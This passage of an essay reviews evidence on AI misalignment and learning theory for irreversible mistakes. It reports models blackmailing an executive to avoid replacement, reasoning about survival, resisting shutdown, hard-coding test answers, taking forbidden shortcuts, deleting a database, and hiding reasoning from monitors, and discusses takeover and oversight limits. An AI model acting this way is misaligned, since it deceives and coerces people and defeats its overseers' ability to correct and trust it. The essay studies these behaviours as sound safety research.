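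Gemini's written reasoning suggested why it had hesitated. In a third of its failures under the first set of instructions, and 89 percent of the much smaller number under the second, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared this to a player in an escape room who finds the key, hears that taking it will end the game early, and reasonably suspects that the announcement is another puzzle.

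Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and still saw some resistance. But when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their own set-up, it reduced resistance less than theirs did, which supports the view that wording matters.

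Readers of the post objected that this doesn't make the behaviour harmless. One argued that the model may well have worked out that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, but gave more weight to an explicit order. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, as do many other things people don't want, such as acquiring power, and developers can't write an instruction against each of them. A co-author of the post replied that a model which takes its goals from its instructions is much safer than one with goals of its own, because people can tell the first kind what takes priority.

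The experiment is good evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear orders, at least in these models, although 1,000 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It is weak evidence about how a much more capable model would behave on a long task where nobody has thought to mention shutdown.

### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic's 2025 research on "agentic misalignment", which put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, led to a similar dispute. In the best-known dilemma, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Models often threatened to expose him. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* cites rates above 80 percent for models from every major provider, and 96 percent for Claude Opus 4, under specific conditions.

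Summerfield and colleagues note that, according to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The study therefore shows what models can do, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues in reply that a contrived test can still be informative, and that such similar results from so many companies' models are unlikely to be a fluke. That's fair, but the similarity doesn't show what caused the behavior, since the models could all have responded to the same hint in the story.

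According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, other researchers (Hopman and colleagues) then looked for the cause by removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without it, the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed the executive fell from 86 to 18 percent, so the instruction mattered a great deal but did not explain all of the blackmail.

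*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested whether the reasons models gave were the reasons they acted. Four models had written things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before deciding on blackmail. The researchers took 20 such runs from each model, went back to each sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there 100 times. They compared runs in which the sentence's idea never came back with runs that kept it. Removing talk of self-preservation hardly changed what the models did, and sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

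This suggests that the models were mostly rationalising when they wrote about survival. But a tendency can affect behaviour without appearing in any one sentence, so the result is stronger evidence against the stated motive than against hidden motives.

In May 2026 Anthropic published its own diagnosis, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, directly or as a side effect of teaching other skills, or had left a gap, and concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no tools for the model to use. In an unfamiliar role as an agent, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had read about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related scenario about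 sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

If they are right, the cause was that the model had learned how to behave well in chat but not elsewhere. This is neither simple incompetence nor a secret plan, and it resembles the CoinRun agent's fault.

The diagnosis also changes how to interpret the near-zero blackmail rate that Leike reported from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, but in very different situations the model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. In experiments on an older model, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the AI refused, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training the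 model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked just as well with a small fraction of the data, and improved its behaviour more widely.

Later models have improved unevenly. *From 8B to frontier*, a 2026 rerun of the scenarios, found misbehaviour in at most 1 percent of runs for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94 percent of runs. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never blackmailed but leaked secrets in 49 percent of runs, so a researcher who tested only for blackmail would have wrongly called it safe.

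### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Another way to look for an aim is to run the same task many times. A system that pursues the wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same direction, while a muddled one should go wrong in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose a shop needs 100 crates a day. One ordering system always orders 110, so its bias is 10, its variance is zero and its mean squared error is 100. Another orders 90 on half the days and 110 on the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance and mean squared error are both 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence",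 which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to one question about being disconnected, so its responses don't suggest a settled view on its own survival.

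The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents and will less often involve the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This is reassuring up to a point. Scattered errors are easier to deal with when people can compare several attempts. Averaging ten independent orders would cut the second shop's error from 100 to 10 but leave the first shop's at 100. Averaging doesn't help with actions like deleting a database, though. The tests also had clear right answers and, the researchers believe, no badly specified goals. They worry that where developers do specify a goal badly, bias would come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI's long-running model, which spent an hour getting around restrictions to finish a task,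 was persistent enough to pursue such a goal.

Consistent errors don't prove intent either. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has probably just learned the wrong date. A misaligned system could also look erratic if it misbehaves only when it sees a rare opportunity.

### Tests an investigator can run

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, calls the search for evidence of bad intent "model incrimination". A later paper, *Model Incrimination*, provides six practice cases and a protocol that starts with listing possible explanations. Each explanation should predict something the others don't.

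Clarifying the instruction is usually the easiest test. In one case from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and broke the rule when that tool stopped working. It obeyed once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. But a clarification can also suggest to a model that it is being watched. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated on a programming task by hard-coding the test answers, and stopped when it had to note after every turn whether it was at risk of cheating. The researchers took this as a sign of poor judgement, but a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being watched might have stopped too.

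An investigator can also change the incentive, and check whether the model could have done the right thing. The essay describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to software that already contained many errors the check would reject. In 13 percent of runs, the model took a forbidden shortcut instead of fixing the errors. It took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It also never advised somebody else to leave the errors alone, which it would be expected to do sometimes if it had misunderstood the task. So the model knew the right answer and apparently took the shortcut to avoid the effort.

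The investigators then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it had done wrong might choose a narrow review after cheating, but this model never chose one more often after cheating than after honest work. They concluded that it was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly defying its developers. They admit the test could have missed such defiance, because the model may have recognised the test, found it confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide that it had done so.

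Repeating the run shows whether a failure was a fluke or happens regularly. This requires a complete record of the conversation and the files as they were at the time, and even that may not be enough if the model used websites that have since changed. Investigators also need to test changes in combination, because if either of two hints in a prompt is enough to cause the behaviour, removing them one at a time will make both look harmless. Results from one model may not apply to another. A reader of *Why did my model do that* made this objection about o3, and expected reasoning models to get away with seeming confused more often in future.

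A model's written reasoning is often the best source of ideas about what happened, as with Gemini's suspicion of the shutdown message. But it can leave out important influences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and picked out cases where the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted parts of its reasoning into a version of the question without the hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model reached the wrong answer. The hint had influenced many small steps, none of which looked suspicious alone.

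Visible reasoning is also becoming less available as a source of evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI also said that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. This is a particular problem for investigations, because investigators often learn what to ask from the reasoning, and a monitor that accurately answers yes-or-no questions is useful only once somebody has thought of the right question.

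Researchers hope to look inside the model instead, but the results so far are modest. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI investigators to predict how editing a model's prompt would change its behaviour. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those that only read the transcript. To compare such tools more fairly, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. Investigators can check their conclusions about these models against the truth, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed in ordinary training.

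### How far a test should move the odds

Together, these tests are much more useful than the original incident alone. Suppose that 5 percent of 2,000 AI systems are misaligned and the rest are merely confused. An alarming behaviour appears in 40 percent of the misaligned systems and 20 percent of the confused ones. After investigators clarify the instructions, the behaviour persists in 60 percent of the misaligned systems that showed it and 5 percent of the confused systems that did.

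| Group | Misaligned | Not misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Show the behaviour | 40 | 380 | 9.5% |
| Still show it after clarification | 24 | 19 | 56% |
| Stop after clarification | 16 | 361 | 4.2% |

Multiplying the odds gives the same result. The starting odds of misalignment are 1 to 19. The behaviour multiplies them by 2, and its persistence multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12, which gives 24 to 19, or about 56 percent. After the alarming behaviour alone, the chance of an innocent explanation is still above 90 percent. The follow-up test shifts the odds much more because innocent systems rarely fail it.

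The test is useful only if it separates confused systems from misaligned ones. If the clarification is badly worded and 30 percent of confused systems still misbehave, the final figure is only about 17 percent. If misaligned systems are clever enough to stop as often as confused ones do, the test cannot tell them apart and the figure stays at 9.5 percent.

The starting probability also matters. With the same evidence, someone who began at 0.5 percent would end at about 11 percent, and someone who began at 20 percent would end at about 86 percent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defends a sceptical starting point by listing ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more ordinary explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results in place of false, damaging claims about Anthropic. This looked like deception to protect the company, but the model had interpreted the claims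 as an attempt to hijack it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that some Claude models refused to help with certain safety research. Anthropic looked into similar refusals by a later model and thought it may have mistaken the requests for attempts to trick it. The ten cases in the warning-shot essay were selected to make this point, so they show that innocent explanations are common enough to check for, but they can't be used to estimate a base rate.

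### What each misreading costs

If developers mistake misalignment for incompetence, they make an easy fix and build a stronger system with the same fault. They may even conclude that making the system more capable will solve the problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 companion piece to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist tricks an AI system into helping to make a biological weapon. Developers might say the trick worked only because the system was too stupid to see through it, and use the disaster as a reason to make AI more intelligent.

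The essay also contrasts AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire to probable causes such as damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. It criticises AI developers for just retraining a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Kutasov and colleagues partly answer this criticism, because they tested explanations and identified what the training had lacked, but they didn't trace the fault inside the model as NASA's engineers did with the fire.

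Mistaking confusion for misalignment usually does less harm than the reverse. A company may delay a useful product, or pay for heavy monitoring when a clearer instruction would have worked. If a missed case of misalignment does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a company should respond once the probability of misalignment passes 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. In the worked example, the first incident alone just reaches that level. If the two errors are equally harmful, the company should wait until the probability passes 50 percent. For a strong system, a missed case could do far more than ten times the harm of a false alarm.

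The company also has options between ignoring the incident and withdrawing the model. It can monitor the model more closely, which makes it somewhat less useful, or give the safety team more staff and computing power while the investigation continues.

Each false alarm makes people less likely to listen to the next warning. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said that the point of the blackmail exercise was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people", but *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that sensational reports make later, genuine cases less credible. People can also get used to real warnings. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people have already dismissed models' attempts to deceive or escape because they were rare, happened in contrived tests and might have been role play, and that when the next model tries a little harder,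 people will treat it as old news.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions, which the ape researchers seldom did. Terrace's negative results led funders to withdraw wholesale from that field, and research on AI misalignment could similarly lose support if its most famous examples turn out to be mistakes.

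## Can a learner succeed when some mistakes are permanent?

A company that misreads one failure can often learn from the next. Learning theory, the mathematics of how programs improve with experience, has exact results for cases where a single mistake can prevent any further attempts. The basic result is discouraging, but researchers have found several ways around it, each requiring an extra assumption.

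Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the learner, acts in a series of steps. At each step it is in some state, such as a rover's position on a hillside, and chooses an action, such as driving north. The action leads, perhaps partly by chance, to a new state and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon, *T*, is the number of steps.

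Regret is the reward that a learner loses compared with the best policy for its environment. A learner that starts out ignorant will lose some reward, so theorists usually ask whether its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, *T*. If regret is √*T*, the learner loses 10 over 100 steps and 1,000 over a million, so its average loss per step falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and it ends up acting almost as well as if it had known the best policy from the start. A learner whose regret is *T*/10 never learns in this sense, because its average loss stays at 0.1 per step however long it runs.

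A trap is a situation from which the learner can never get back to good outcomes. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines it as a situation where, once the learner enters, its regret must grow in proportion to the horizon.

### Two doors

Suppose a learner must choose between two identical doors. Behind one it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it gets 0 forever. It can't go back after choosing, and it has no way to tell beforehand which door is which.

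There are two possible worlds, one where the left door is good and one where the right door is. Take any policy, and let *a* be the probability that it chooses the left door. This probability is the same in both worlds, because they look the same until the learner has chosen. The best policy earns *T* in either world, so the learner's expected regret is (1 − *a*)*T* if the left door is good and *aT* if the right door is. The average of the two is

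½[(1 − *a*)*T* + *aT*] = *T*/2.

Two numbers can't both be below their average, so the learner loses at least *T*/2 in at least one of the worlds, or 500 when *T* = 1,000. The proof covers every policy, so a better algorithm or a faster computer doesn't help. Kosoy gives a close variant of this example, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

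If the learner can undo a mistake, the difficulty almost disappears. For example, if it chooses at random and needs two steps to correct a wrong choice, its expected regret is 1, however long the horizon.

It also helps to have a hint, such as a sign on the doors that is right 90 percent of the time. A learner that follows the sign has an expected regret of 100 over 1,000 steps instead of 500. But regret still grows in proportion to *T*, because a wrong choice is permanent. Optimists about AI in effect expect the failures of weak systems to provide a very reliable sign.

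### What the usual guarantees assume

Most algorithms with proven guarantees try every action often enough to find out what it does, so they need an assumption that makes traps harmless. Many theorists assume that the environment returns to its starting state at regular intervals, as a video game does. Others assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious method, measuring regret only from the state the learner has reached. A learner stuck in a trap then counts as successful, because nothing it could do there would earn more.

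Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this forgiving standard is dangerous to aim for. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its own policy and the best value still available from its position goes to zero with probability 1. (A computable environment is roughly any world that a computer program could simulate. Value means expected future reward, scaled so that 1 is the maximum.)

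Their main theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings the value close to 1 for good. Under that assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

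The proof first shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it gives up on some course of action after a thousand attempts. There is a computable environment that matches the real one so far but gives maximum reward forever after attempt 1,001. The agent's experience can't rule this environment out, and the agent is supposed to become optimal there too, so it has to make the extra attempt. The same argument applies after every later attempt, so the agent tries everything infinitely often. If some course of action has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 percent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

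The danger comes from insisting on success in every computable world, however far-fetched, so not every curious learner is doomed. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability can make the same sensible choice and stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the risk, but it then has no guarantee of ever finding the best policy.

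### Keeping a way back

A more modest learner explores only where it can probably return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out. In their model, the learner is unsure how its environment works and assigns a probability to each possibility. Someone may recall it at a random time. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that would then bring the learner home with probability at least δ, averaged over everything the learner is unsure about.

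The learner must be able to follow the return policy using only what it knows. If one of two paths leads home and the other is fatal, a learner that can't tell them apart isn't safe, even though a way home exists.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also solve a vast range of other famously hard problems. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their second theorem lets them replace all the possible environments with a single average one, provided they add a penalty for uncertainty, a number that is never above zero, to the reward of each action. The value they calculate is then never higher than the true expected value, as long as total reward always lies between 0 and 1. The penalty is the sum, over all possible next states, of

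E[min(0, *P* − E[*P*])],

where *P* is the uncertain probability of reaching that state and E means the average over the learner's beliefs.

The penalty is necessary because averages are misleading here. Say there is a 50 percent chance that a rover can climb a ledge. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying is sure to get home. But the real ledge is either climbable or not, and if the first attempt fails, all the others will too. With the penalty, the calculated chance of getting home over this ledge is zero, although the true chance is 50 percent. The method is therefore safe but sometimes too cautious.

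They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so many moves were one-way. They measured how much the rover learned by how far its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
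| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The reckless rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so more caution doesn't always mean less learning. But among the three safe rovers, the most cautious learned much less than the least cautious. No exploration was possible when the required chance was 100 percent.

Unlike the learner at the two doors, the rover could measure slopes from a distance, so it could learn about a crater without driving into it. A learner with this rule would refuse to choose either door.

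### An adviser who never makes fatal mistakes

The learner can also get help from an adviser who already knows how to avoid the traps. In Kosoy's model, which she calls delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can hand any step to the adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. In every state, the adviser must avoid all actions that lead into traps, but needs only a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. With ε = 0.01, the adviser can waste almost 99 steps out of 100.

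The learner starts with a finite list of *N* hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. One of them must be true. The algorithm runs in intervals:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether any surviving hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action.
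3. If none does, it acts. Otherwise it delegates the step.
4. It updates all the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

Delegating a step can rule out a rival to the learner's chosen hypothesis. The chosen hypothesis predicts that the adviser will take the planned action with probability above ε, while the rival predicts that the adviser never will. If the adviser takes the action, the rival is wrong. The list of hypotheses is finite, so the learner needs to settle only a limited number of such disagreements.

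Kosoy measures the horizon by a discount factor γ, where a reward one step later counts γ times as much. A learner with γ = 0.99 looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps ahead. For γ close enough to 1, she proves that average regret per step is less than

*C* × [*N*⁶ ln *N* × (1/ε + *A*) × (*t* + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where *C* is a constant, *A* is the number of actions and *t* reflects how much a non-fatal mistake can cost. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the learner looks 10,000 times as far ahead, the bound on its average regret falls tenfold, while the number of times it needs help rises only about tenfold. It can also end up much better than its adviser, since it learns which of the adviser's safe actions are good.

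The guarantee weakens quickly as the list of hypotheses gets longer. Doubling *N* nearly triples the bound, and a realistic list of ways the world might work would be enormous.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose a similar agent, Mentee, that works without a finite list. It lets a mentor take over when it expects to learn a lot by watching. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. They also ran simulations on a ten-by-ten grid where about a fifth of the squares were traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7 percent of its steps and earned more than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own.

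### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In the real world, a learner almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs some way to apply old advice to new cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a measure of distance between situations. They assume local generalisation: if the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice would give by at most *L* times the distance between the two. (By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, such as a fatal crash.)

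The learner's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances at each step, so even a 99.9 percent chance per step leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the learner's, and the goal is for this total to go to zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows.

Local generalisation isn't enough on its own. Their first theorem states that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than *T*, worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as *T* goes to infinity. In some environments, such a learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

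The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, with *L* = 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. At least 9,000 sections get no advice, and the learner guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

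The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension *d*, a standard measure of how complicated the patterns in a class can be. They also assume that situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region, which a number σ between 0 and 1 measures. (A stricter measure of complexity, the Littlestone dimension, lets them drop the second assumption.) For two possible actions and situations described by *n* numbers, their algorithm achieves

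- expected regret of at most order (*dL*/σ) × *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × log *T*
- expected requests for help of at most order *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) × [(*d*/σ) log *T* + *D*^*n*], where *D* is the greatest distance between two situations.

"At most order" means up to a constant factor. If *D* stays bounded, both regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help go to zero.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a rule about when to ask the mentor. The ordinary method predicts what the mentor would do and occasionally asks to check itself, which keeps wrong predictions rare. Before acting on a prediction, the learner looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor instead. This limits the loss from each mistake to *L* times the short distance between the two situations. Since mistakes are also rare,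 the total loss is small.

The 2024 paper ended by asking whether a learner could also earn high rewards in an environment with traps and no resets, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answered yes a year later. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so a learner that falls into a trap gets no credit for making the best of it. Under similar assumptions, now applied to where each action leads, regret is at most of order

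*L* × *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* log *T* + 1/σ),

and requests for help are at most of order

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* + 1/σ + E[*D*^*n*]).

The proof divides regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would. A mistake can lose up to *T* steps of reward, but the earlier method makes the total chance of a mistake shrink towards zero as *T* grows. Regret is at most about *T* times that chance, so it grows more slowly than *T*.

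It may grow only very slightly more slowly. Ignoring constants and the other factors, these are the horizons at which *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) falls to a tenth of *T*:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (*n*) | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 million |
| 5 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10 billion trillion |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely useful when *n* is large, but suggest that giving the learner some initial data could improve them a lot. They also acknowledge that their learner has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do.

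In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) showed how poorly this can work with the CoinRun agent, which had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. They let it ask an expert program for help whenever it seemed uncertain. Help improved its results, but it mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the wall. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was unsure of its next action, and about as well as using a detector of unusual scenes. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin, so the agent did not recognize a misplaced coin as unfamiliar. A modern language model represents far more of its surroundings than this small agent in a simple game, but any learner could miss a danger in the same way if the relevant feature never mattered during training.

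### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid disasters that nobody has thought of. The agent assigns a probability to each of its models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It asks a mentor to act if that policy's worst-case value is zero, or if a randomly drawn pair of world and mentor models suggests that the mentor would do better by a random margin. At the two doors, an agent with β = 0.95 would see a possible value of zero behind each door and ask the mentor to act.

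They prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking goes to zero. Their main safety theorem covers any event that a program within certain limits on time and memory could recognise. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*),

the agent never causes the event for the first time, though the mentor might. Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and *c* is a positive constant that depends on the event.

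The proof uses an imaginary twin of the real world that is identical until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as the event hasn't happened, no evidence can distinguish the twin from the real world, so the agent can never dismiss it. The constant *c* is the twin's initial probability divided by the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's worst-case calculation always includes the twin, and any policy that immediately causes the event looks worthless. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it.

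The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1, then β = 0.999 guarantees nothing, but β = 0.99999 gives a probability of 99 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise *w*. They also say that nobody could run the full agent, because the calculations are intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

The theorem also treats good and bad events alike. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave any unprecedented event to its mentor, whether it was the first cure for a disease or the first engineered plague. That may be fine for an AI system that does routine work, but people want strong systems largely to do things nobody has done before.

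### Doing nothing instead of asking

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that has nobody to ask for help but has the safe option of abstaining and receiving zero. If it acts, it can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. They assume that acting is better than abstaining in the most familiar situation, and that the reward for acting differs between two situations by at most *L* times the distance between them.

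They prove that caution is necessary. If the average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, because extremely strange situations occasionally occur, then for some reward function any algorithm that always acts on the first step has infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution has limits. If all *T* situations lie at distance *T* from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than *T*. Like the proof with the doors, this proof averages over two worlds. In one, acting always earns 1, and in the other, acting is disastrous far from the familiar situation. A learner that ever acts has average regret of at least (*LT* − 1)/2, and one that never acts has average regret of *T*/2.

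Between these extremes, the algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where its experience so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. If situations all come from one fixed distribution, its regret grows more slowly than *T*. But when the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted, so waiting has no quasi-option value here unless information arrives from somewhere else.

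### From a cautious robot to AI developers

The learner in all of these papers is a single agent. Plaut and colleagues imagine an AI surgeon with a human doctor ready to take over, or a self-driving car with a backup driver. Today's coding agents fit this setup well. An agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database could stop and ask the user before running any unfamiliar destructive command, and the user would usually know the answer.

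The optimistic argument is about a different learner, the developers and governments who decide which AI systems to build and release. The papers don't make this comparison, but most parts of the model have a counterpart in the argument.

| In the model | In the papers' examples | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | AI surgeon, self-driving car, rover | Developers and regulators |
| State | The patient, the road, the terrain | Which AI systems exist, what they can access and how far people depend on them |
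| Action | Cut, brake, drive north | Train, test, release or withdraw a system |
| Trap | A death, a crash, a crater | Catastrophe |
| Adviser | Doctor, backup driver | Auditors, outside experts, trusted older AI systems |

A deployment is recoverable in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense if developers know in advance how they would undo it and are likely to succeed. This is usually true of a weak system that runs on the developer's own servers with narrow access and good backups. Developers can't undo the release of a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety has to be judged for a whole plan rather than for each action, since a step that is safe once may be unsafe when repeated. For example, a hospital can easily return to its old methods after relying on an AI system for a month, but perhaps not after twenty years.

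Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can explore and recover from mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Optimists hope that society can learn from weak AI systems in a similar way. But parents can draw on years of experience as adults, and nobody yet has experience of living with strong AI.

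The most serious gap in the comparison is that Kosoy's adviser has to avoid traps in every state, while auditors and older AI systems have experience only of weak systems. The adviser in these models also takes the action itself, whereas human overseers would mostly approve or reject an AI system's proposals. Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor might never stumble into a complicated disaster alone, yet fail to recognise the steps towards it when someone else suggests them. A strong system could propose many such steps.

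The other gap is local generalisation, which is a mathematical version of the claim that lessons transfer. Small steps between AI models help only if *L* is moderate. If two successive models are 0.01 apart and *L* is 1, copying the old safety measures adds at most one percentage point of risk. If *L* is 100, it could add 100 points, so the guarantee doesn't limit the risk at all. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example in which a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray look almost the same. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the learner would need a description that treated the two spots as very different. Similarly, two AI models might get nearly the same test scores even though only the more capable one could succeed in taking over. The evidence on transfer between today's models can't show how large *L* is at the point where a takeover could succeed.

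In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner gets information only from its mentor and never from its own near misses, which are the optimists' main source of knowledge. They name learning from near misses as a subject for future work, and give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a bad but survivable case of food poisoning. Their results therefore neither prove nor refute the claim that survivable AI failures can make later systems safe. A proof would have to assume that small failures resemble a large one closely enough for a learner to anticipate it.

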